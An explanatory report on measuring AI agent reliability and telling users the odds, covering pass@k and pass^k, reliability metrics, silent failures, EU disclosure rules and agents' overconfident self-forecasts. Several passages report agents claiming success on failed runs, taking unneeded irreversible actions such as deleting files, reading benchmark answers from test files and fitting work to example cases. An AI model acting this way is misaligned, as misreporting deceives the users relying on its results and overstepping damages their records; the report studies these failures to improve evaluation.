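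Pass@k suits a person who can recognize a good result and try again after a bad one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends it for work such as generating code or ideas, where someone can choose the best of several outputs. But few people check perfectly. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants correctly identified 92% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. If a user with those abilities tries agent A up to three times and stops at the first result they accept, they end up with a correct result 81% of the time, not the 97% given by pass@3, and with a wrong one 18% of the time. On a task that agent B can never do, the same user accepts a wrong result within three tries 86% of the time.

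Failed attempts may also do damage. Li and colleagues analyzed 12 models and found that 43% of failed runs had made an unintended extra change to the records. Their software restores the records before every run, so pass@20 applies to users who can undo whatever the previous attempt did.

For a user who runs the same job every day, pass^k is the chance of getting through k days without a failure. Over 20 working days, that chance is less than 0.1% for agent A and 70% for agent B. Both agents average six failures in 20 runs, but agent B's failures are all on jobs it can never do. The user could identify those jobs by checking agent B's work on the first day, then keep the agent for the others.

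Pass^k never rises as k grows, so it means little unless the report states k. It is too strict when an occasional failure is easy to fix, and the average number of failures per month is then more informative. Pass^k also measures repeats of an identical task, whereas daily work involves new invoices and differently worded requests, so an agent that passes the same test 20 times may still fail when the details change.

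### What it takes to support a claim of 99%

High success rates need a lot of evidence. To support a success rate of s at 95% confidence, an agent needs N successes in a row, where s^N is at most 0.05. This is the same calculation that gives the lower bound from a flawless record.

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
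| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The agent's true success rate also has to be higher than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 99%, it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 74% of the time.

A 99% time horizon needs this much evidence from tasks near that length, and repeating a few tasks is not enough. METR's runs cover tasks from seconds to many hours long, with only six attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 runs on each of 231 tasks, but even that gives a lower bound of only 86% on its success rate for any one of those tasks.

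Faulty tests also make high reliability hard to measure. If a benchmark wrongly rejects 1% of correct results, a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing 299 times in a row. Many benchmarks have more errors than that. Researchers who audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks found errors in 24 of them. Rodrigues and colleagues had an engineer check 81 of the mechanical parts in their study without seeing the automatic verdicts, and he disagreed with 14 of the verdicts. Ten of those disagreements came from one task whose instructions had two reasonable readings. Researchers have to find and fix errors like these before they can measure 99% reliability, which helps explain why high-reliability horizons are rare.

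### Princeton's twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from the success rate. The paper, published in February and revised in June, proposes twelve metrics and groups them into four categories borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Category | What the metrics measure |
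|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
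| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The revised study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the audit. Each agent tried every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then tested the agents with reworded requests, changed data formats and faults injected at a 20% rate.

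Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

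In the November version of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales are not directly comparable, because even a weak agent can get a high reliability score. Robustness compares an agent with its own normal accuracy, so the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, close to the 0.94 of the most reliable agent.

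Consistency has a similar property. For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent B would score 1 and agent A 0.16. An agent that failed every task would also score 1. The least accurate agent in the study scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. Small samples also raise the score. With only five runs per task, agent A would average 0.33.

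Most of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents comes from predictability, where they score 0.84 and 0.43. So the finding that reliability has improved less than accuracy depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible. The individual metrics are more useful. For example, the most accurate agent scores 0.54 for separating successes from failures. Given one task it completed and one it failed, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

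The revision also corrected two problems. The original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes and one failure scored the same as three successes and two failures. The test software had also let agents reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer and on public websites. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host them.

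Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the study does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### Silent failures and serious errors

The success rates above don't measure whether a user would notice a failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time and says so is easier to work with than one that fails 5% of the time and reports those failures as successes.

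The share of all runs that end in a silent failure measures this directly. Rodrigues and colleagues also report *claim precision*, the share of an agent's claims of completion that are correct. When agents wrote code for a part in one try, their claim precision was 64%. When they had to look at exact measurements of the finished part before claiming completion, it rose to 96%, and silent failures fell from 14.1% of attempts to 3.2%. Agents that received the measurements but could claim completion without checking their final version had a claim precision of only 68%.

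An agent could achieve high claim precision by claiming to have finished only the easiest tasks. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore report claim precision with the share of attempts that end in a claim.

Reports of a silent-failure rate should state which runs it covers. In a set of tasks involving everyday apps, Advani found that agents claimed success in 76% of the failed runs in which they recorded a verdict. This figure leaves out 3,120 failed runs in which the agent stopped without recording one. The models were also much older than today's. More recent data from Li and colleagues show that failed runs can look normal. In 67% of failures, the agent had changed some records, ended the conversation normally and received no error from its last tool call.

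Success rates also count every failure equally, whether the agent left a booking unchanged or cancelled the wrong one. A run can even count as a success if the agent caused harm along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting files to free up space late in a long run. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible.

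Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are, weighting minor ones at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A firm that could survive many small mistakes but not one large one would need a separate count of severe violations. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

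### What developers publish and what EU law requires

Most published evidence about agents still consists of average benchmark scores. Rabanser and colleagues say agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment. Milletarì and Kundu note that the margin of error is often missing.

Some benchmarks now publish more detail. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports pass@3, pass^3 and the average of three attempts. Its pass^3 scores are one-third to one-half of its pass@3 scores. The public leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes complete records of the graded runs. Advani used them to calculate silent-failure rates that the success scores did not show, so publishing the runs can be more useful than adding another summary figure.

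These examples come from benchmarks and outside researchers. It is unclear how many developers publish repeated-run or silent-failure figures for the agents they sell.

The European Union's AI Act will require some disclosure, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only reconciles supplier invoices would not normally be included. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state their level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. The instructions are written for the organization that uses the system, which may not pass them on to the people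 who rely on the system's results.

The two articles do not specify a metric or a minimum score. A provider could declare 70% for either agent A or agent B without publishing pass^k. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances might cover a sharp fall in success on long tasks, but the text does not mention task length.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety rules.

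## How to tell users the odds before and during a run

After measuring an agent's success rate, a developer has to explain it in words users will understand. People who are told how reliable single steps are tend to overestimate the chance that all of them succeed. The developer can help users work out the chance that the whole task succeeds, or simply state it. Either way, the developer needs a figure that fits the user's own task, and the agent's own estimate is usually too high.

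### Helping people work out the total

McCloy and colleagues tested whether people judge cumulative risks better when they work through them one stage at a time. In one problem, an infection reaches a village every year, and 70% of the villagers escape it each time. Participants had to say how many of 1,000 people would escape it three years in a row. The answer is 343, because 700 escape it in the first year, 490 of those in the second, and 343 of those in the third.

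All 37 participants, most of them undergraduates, answered a question about each year before giving the total. For 19 of them, the questions about the second and third years covered only villagers who had stayed well so far, while for the other 18 they covered all 1,000 villagers. The first group got 22.0 of 24 answers right on average, compared with 15.4 in the second. They also got the three-year total right 77% of the time, compared with 43% for the second group. In a second experiment, 58 students worked out how many people would fall ill at least once. When there were questions about the people who were still well, 58% got the total right, compared with about a quarter without those questions.

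People who got the first experiment's problems wrong mostly made mistakes that Doyle had already found, either subtracting the same 300 villagers every year or leaving the number at 700. McCloy and colleagues wrote a computer program that makes each mistake by skipping part of the correct method. It subtracts 300 every year if it doesn't recalculate how many people fall ill, and its answer stays at 700 if it doesn't update how many are still well.

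One can explain an agent's odds the same way, by counting jobs instead of villagers. Suppose the invoice agent gets 98% of its steps right and the multiplication rule holds. Of 100 jobs, 82 are still free of errors after 10 steps, 67 after 20, 55 after 30, 45 after 40 and 36 after all 50.

These experiments improved people's calculations but did not measure trust or decisions. The participants also had paper, pencils and only three stages to work through. Nobody will do this calculation for 50 steps before handing over a job, so users need the overall odds, and the stages can be used to explain them.

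### Whether an explanation changes what people do

Fansher and colleagues tested whether people take an overall risk more seriously when they can see where it comes from. They ran the study on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, using the risk that at least one person at a table of ten would have COVID-19 if 4% of the community were infected. One group saw a bar chart showing this risk as 40%. Another saw a series of pictures that built up to the 40% step by step. A third read a personal story about catching the virus, and a fourth read the story and saw the chart.

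The analysis covered the 532 people who had planned to eat with someone from outside their home. Those who saw only the chart raised their estimates of the risk but became less concerned about it. The step-by-step pictures did not have this effect. But a survey a few weeks later found no significant difference between the groups in how many people had changed their Thanksgiving plans.

In 2022, Fansher and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invented disease. On a 100-point scale, people who saw the step-by-step pictures rated their understanding 12 points higher than people who saw a single chart, and their trust in the information about 9 points higher. The groups did not differ significantly in how concerned they were, and there is no evidence that explaining the total changed people's decisions.

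People may also have trusted a figure that was too high. The 40% figure is ten times 4%, which would be right only if no table ever had two infected guests. If infections are independent, the chance that at least one of ten guests is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. A clear explanation of an agent's odds could also increase trust in a wrong number.

### Whether a displayed total improves decisions

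The best evidence that it can comes from Parmar and Thomas (2020), *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, which asked 324 students to judge whether simulated flight routes near thunderstorms were safe. Everyone saw 15-minute-old radar images. Three of the four groups also saw one percentage for each route, the chance that it would come too close to hazardous weather at any point in the next 45 minutes. Parmar and Thomas used past storms whose paths they knew, so they could make the percentages more accurate for some groups than for others.

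After each decision, the students rated their confidence in it. The table gives their Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Accuracy of the displayed risk | Tool's own Brier score | Students' Brier score | Students' trust rating |
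|---|---|---|---|
| No risk displayed | | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| About that of current weather forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Possible in the near future | 0.09 | 0.18 | 4.6 |
| Far beyond current forecasts | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4.6 |

The students also got better at telling safe routes from dangerous ones as the tool became more accurate, but it helped only a little at the accuracy of current forecasts. The students' trust did not show how good the tool was, since those with the least accurate version trusted it about as much as the group without a tool trusted their radar display. Parmar and Thomas suspect that their trust questionnaire did not suit a tool that gives probabilities.

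The participants were not pilots, and they regularly saw how the storms had turned out, so they could learn how much to rely on the tool. A user who never checks an agent's work would get no such feedback. Still, the results suggest that a displayed total helps little unless it is accurate.

### A sample notice

*Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* (Waters, Foust and colleagues, 2021) lists the practices that research on communicating health risks recommends. One is to state the period a risk covers, because a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over five years but low over a lifetime. For an agent, the equivalent of that period is the length of the task. Other recommendations are to give the chance of a good outcome as well as a bad one, admit that the figure is uncertain and tell people how to reduce the risk.

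Waters and colleagues recommend percentages or numbers out of 100, but not "1 in N", which people find hard to use. The evidence doesn't clearly favor numbers out of 100 over percentages. McCloy and colleagues found no significant difference between problems described in the two formats, although all their participants gave answers as numbers of people. Parmar and Thomas cite a study of wind forecasts in which people made more mistakes with frequencies. A separate reason to prefer frequencies for agents is that a user might think "36% successful" means that 36% of the invoices will be right, whereas "36 out of 100 jobs" makes clear that the number refers to whole jobs.

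A developer could describe the invoice agent like this:

> 98% accurate per step.

Or it could give the user the following notice:

> You asked the agent to reconcile 20 supplier invoices, which takes about 50 steps. Out of 100 jobs like this, the agent gets about 36 completely right. In the other 64, something is wrong or missing, such as an amount or a purchase order. The agent reports the problem in 44 of those jobs, but in the other 20 it tells you the job is finished. These figures come from 200 test jobs with typed invoices from small firms. The success rate on similar jobs is probably between 30 and 43 out of 100. We have not tested scanned or handwritten invoices, and the agent may do worse on them. We recommend checking each amount against the invoice before you pay it.

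Both describe the same agent if the multiplication rule holds. But readers of the first can't tell that most jobs will fail unless they know the number of steps and do the multiplication. A developer should base the notice on measured results, not on the rule. The figures here are from an invented test in which the agent completed 72 of 200 jobs, reported a problem in 88 and failed silently in 40. The range from 30 to 43 is a 95% confidence interval.

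Waters and colleagues also recommend adding a verbal label such as "high risk" to the number, but the notice leaves this out because people interpret such words very differently. Some take a "small" risk to mean 2%, and others 10%. Whether 36 out of 100 is bad also depends on how serious a failure would be for the user.

The notice could give separate odds for jobs of different sizes. If the agent needs two steps per invoice and ten for the rest, the multiplication rule gives 67 out of 100 for five invoices, 55 for ten and 36 for twenty. Splitting the month into four batches of five would let the bookkeeper find and fix errors in one batch before starting the next, but it would not make a perfect month more likely, because the agent would have to repeat the ten other steps for each batch.

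The format of this proposed notice has not been tested on people who use agents. The evidence behind it concerns infections, storms and cancer risks. The success rate comes first because the notice is much longer than "98% accurate per step", and some users may read only the beginning.

### When test results do not fit the user's job

The number in the notice is useful only if the test jobs resemble the user's. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a difference can matter by giving 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could usually test their work on example cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, scores were on average 18 points out of 100 higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones.

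The gap between example and hidden scores depended on how similar the two sets of cases were. In nine tasks, both sets came from the same source, and on five of these the example scores were at most about 3 points too high. On two tasks where the work had to transfer to new machines or new regions, the example scores were 67 to 70 points too high. Serious faults could go undetected even when the cases were similar. About one in seven attempts at the software tasks passed every check on the example cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

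A benchmark average could overstate an agent's success on a user's jobs for the same reason, though not necessarily by this much. The agents in OWE-Bench could adjust their work to fit the example cases, and some did. An agent that reconciles invoices doesn't necessarily know which invoices a test will include, but it can do worse on messy scans if it was tested on typed invoices.

The firm can learn more by testing the agent on past months for which the firm already has correct accounts. If the agent got 4 of 12 months completely right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 14% to 61%. That would rule out a claimed success rate of 90%, but the firm still couldn't tell whether the agent will succeed in a quarter of months or half of them.

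### Calibration and discrimination

The agent could also forecast its own success on the particular job. The value of its forecasts depends on two separate properties. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the agent succeeds. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

Suppose the agent does ten jobs and gets four of them right. The table shows two sets of forecasts for these jobs.

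| | Forecast for each of the four successes | Forecast for each of the six failures | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second set | 95% | 85% | 89% | 40% |

The first set is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. It could help the firm decide whether to use the agent, but not find the six results that need fixing. The forecasts in the second set are much too high, but they separate the successes from the failures perfectly. If the firm keeps records, it can learn that a forecast of 95% means a good result and 85% means a bad one. It can't correct the first set this way, because every job has the same forecast.

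### How well agents forecast their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports both properties for three models on 100 software tasks. Before each run, a copy of the model estimated the chance of success from the task and the existing code. After the run, a copy read the proposed change and estimated the chance it was correct. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.50.

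| Model | Average forecast after the run | Actual success rate | Discrimination before the run | Discrimination after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and their forecasts barely separated good work from bad. The forecasts made after the run, when the models could see the finished change, separated the two slightly less well than those made before it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A plausible-looking change may distract the model from what makes the task hard. In one task, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before the run, because the agent would need to know an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. After the run, the model raised its forecast to 82% because the change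 looked sound, but the change was wrong.

Several models can agree on a forecast and still be wrong, so asking more than one doesn't solve the problem. Before the run, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether success was more likely than failure, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Telling the model to look for bugs after the run made its forecasts more realistic. In one case where a change failed, an ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of being correct. A review that looked for bugs lowered the estimate to 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. Reviews that looked for bugs cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

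For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts for good and bad changes by about the same amount, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts mathematically improved calibration more. The average gap between forecasts and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 when the model looked for bugs, and to 0.01 with rescaling. But rescaling cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. It also requires checked results from similar jobs, since a correction based on 5-step tasks could leave forecasts for 50-step tasks much too high.

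Newer models are overconfident too. After each run in OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues asked the model to read the log and forecast its score on the hidden cases. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average and by 40 for the worst, Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it in only 55% of runs. The models were forecasting a score out of 100 rather than the probability of completing a task, so these figures are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

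In half of the runs, the models mentioned that their work might not hold up on other cases, but their forecasts for those runs were just as far above the actual scores as in the other runs. A warning in an agent's final report may therefore be a poor guide to how cautious its forecast is.

The forecasts were more useful for choosing between attempts. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement possible from choosing the best one in hindsight. Choosing by the score on the example cases gave 50%. A firm that runs the same job several times could use the agent's forecasts to decide which result to check first, even if it should otherwise ignore them.

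Unlike rescaling, training might improve discrimination. But if only the outcome of a whole run can serve as a label, as Hathidara argues, each training example requires a complete run with a known result. Such examples are hard to collect for long jobs, and if silent failures go unnoticed, the agent would learn to be confident about bad work.

### Forecasts during a run

An accurate warning halfway through would let the user stop a run that was going to fail. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can provide one. Five models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. The chance that a successful run had higher stated confidence than a failed one was 0.85 at the end but only 0.60 halfway through. None of the other measures tested did better at the halfway point.

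Li and colleagues think this is partly because agents often change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had 8.5. An agent may be confident in a line of search that it later abandons, or doubtful before it finds a better one. Its confidence predicted the result better after the last change of direction.

The forecasts were also too high. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of these runs succeeded. Average confidence was still 65% at the end, so even the forecasts that were good at telling successful runs from failed ones would have misled a user who took them literally.

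On command-line tasks, confidence was a better guide earlier. Halfway through, discrimination was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more here because actions change files, whereas an agent that only reads web pages can easily start again. Posting corrections to a ledger is more like the command-line tasks in this respect, but nobody has shown that the result applies to bookkeeping.

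Results were less encouraging on the software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate of 27%. The forecasts fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a user watching the number drop might have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

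The two studies' results also differ for forecasts made at the end of a run, where discrimination was 0.85 on the research questions but between 0.51 and 0.58 on the software tasks. The studies used different tasks, models and methods. Li and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work for a forecast, while the other study used a new copy that reviewed the finished change. It is unclear which difference matters most, so a developer would have to test an agent's forecasts on the kind of work the agent is sold to do.

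Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using the agent's confidence. One made the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped during the run. The other let it finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, so users doing web research may do better to let a run finish and then consider repeating it. If the agent has been changing a ledger, someone has to restore the original records before repeating the run.

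A progress display can mislead people even without a forecast. At step 40 of 50, a user who sees "80% complete" may conclude that the job will probably succeed. But the invoice agent may already have made errors, so the odds of a perfect job rise to 82% only if the bookkeeper has checked the first 40 steps and found them all correct. A display that separates checked steps from completed ones would let users see when their odds have improved.

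### When a low success rate is good enough

Whether an agent is worth using depends on the cost of each outcome as well as the odds, so the "36 out of 100" in the sample notice could put people off an agent that would save them money. This concern is reasonable because participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues already bid less for an AI tool than its success rate justified.

Suppose the bookkeeper needs five hours to reconcile the invoices by hand, at a cost of $200, and always gets them right. A run of the agent costs $5, and checking the result costs $40. If the agent reports a problem or the check finds an error, the bookkeeper does the whole job by hand. An unnoticed error costs the firm $1,000 on average, for example because the firm pays the wrong supplier.

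With the figures in the notice, the agent reports a problem in 44% of jobs, which the bookkeeper then does by hand without a check. The other 56% need checking, and 20% of all jobs turn out to be silent failures. If the check catches all of these and never rejects a correct result, the expected cost is

$5 + 0.44 × $200 + 0.56 × $40 + 0.20 × $200 = $155.40.

This costs about $45 less than doing the job by hand, even though the agent fails almost two times in three. The saving depends on how well the bookkeeper checks the agent's work.

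| How the firm does the job | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| By hand | $200 |
| Agent, with a check that catches every silent failure | $155 |
| Agent, with a check that catches 52% of them | $232 |
| Agent, with no check | $293 |

In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people recognized 52% of the wrong answers. The bookkeeper would have to catch at least 72% of the silent failures to make the agent cheaper than working by hand.

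The best choice changes if mistakes are cheap. Suppose an unnoticed error costs only $200 because it is found the next month and is easy to correct. The firm would then pay $133 per job on average by skipping the check, which is less than it would pay to check the results or do the work by hand. Even if the check would catch every error, skipping it saves money as long as an unnoticed error costs less than $312.

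The user knows these costs better than the developer, but can't do these calculations without the success rate and the share of silent failures. Someone who mistakes "98% accurate per step" for a 98% chance that the whole job is right would expect to pay $25 per unchecked job ($5 plus 2% of $1,000), but the true figure is $293.
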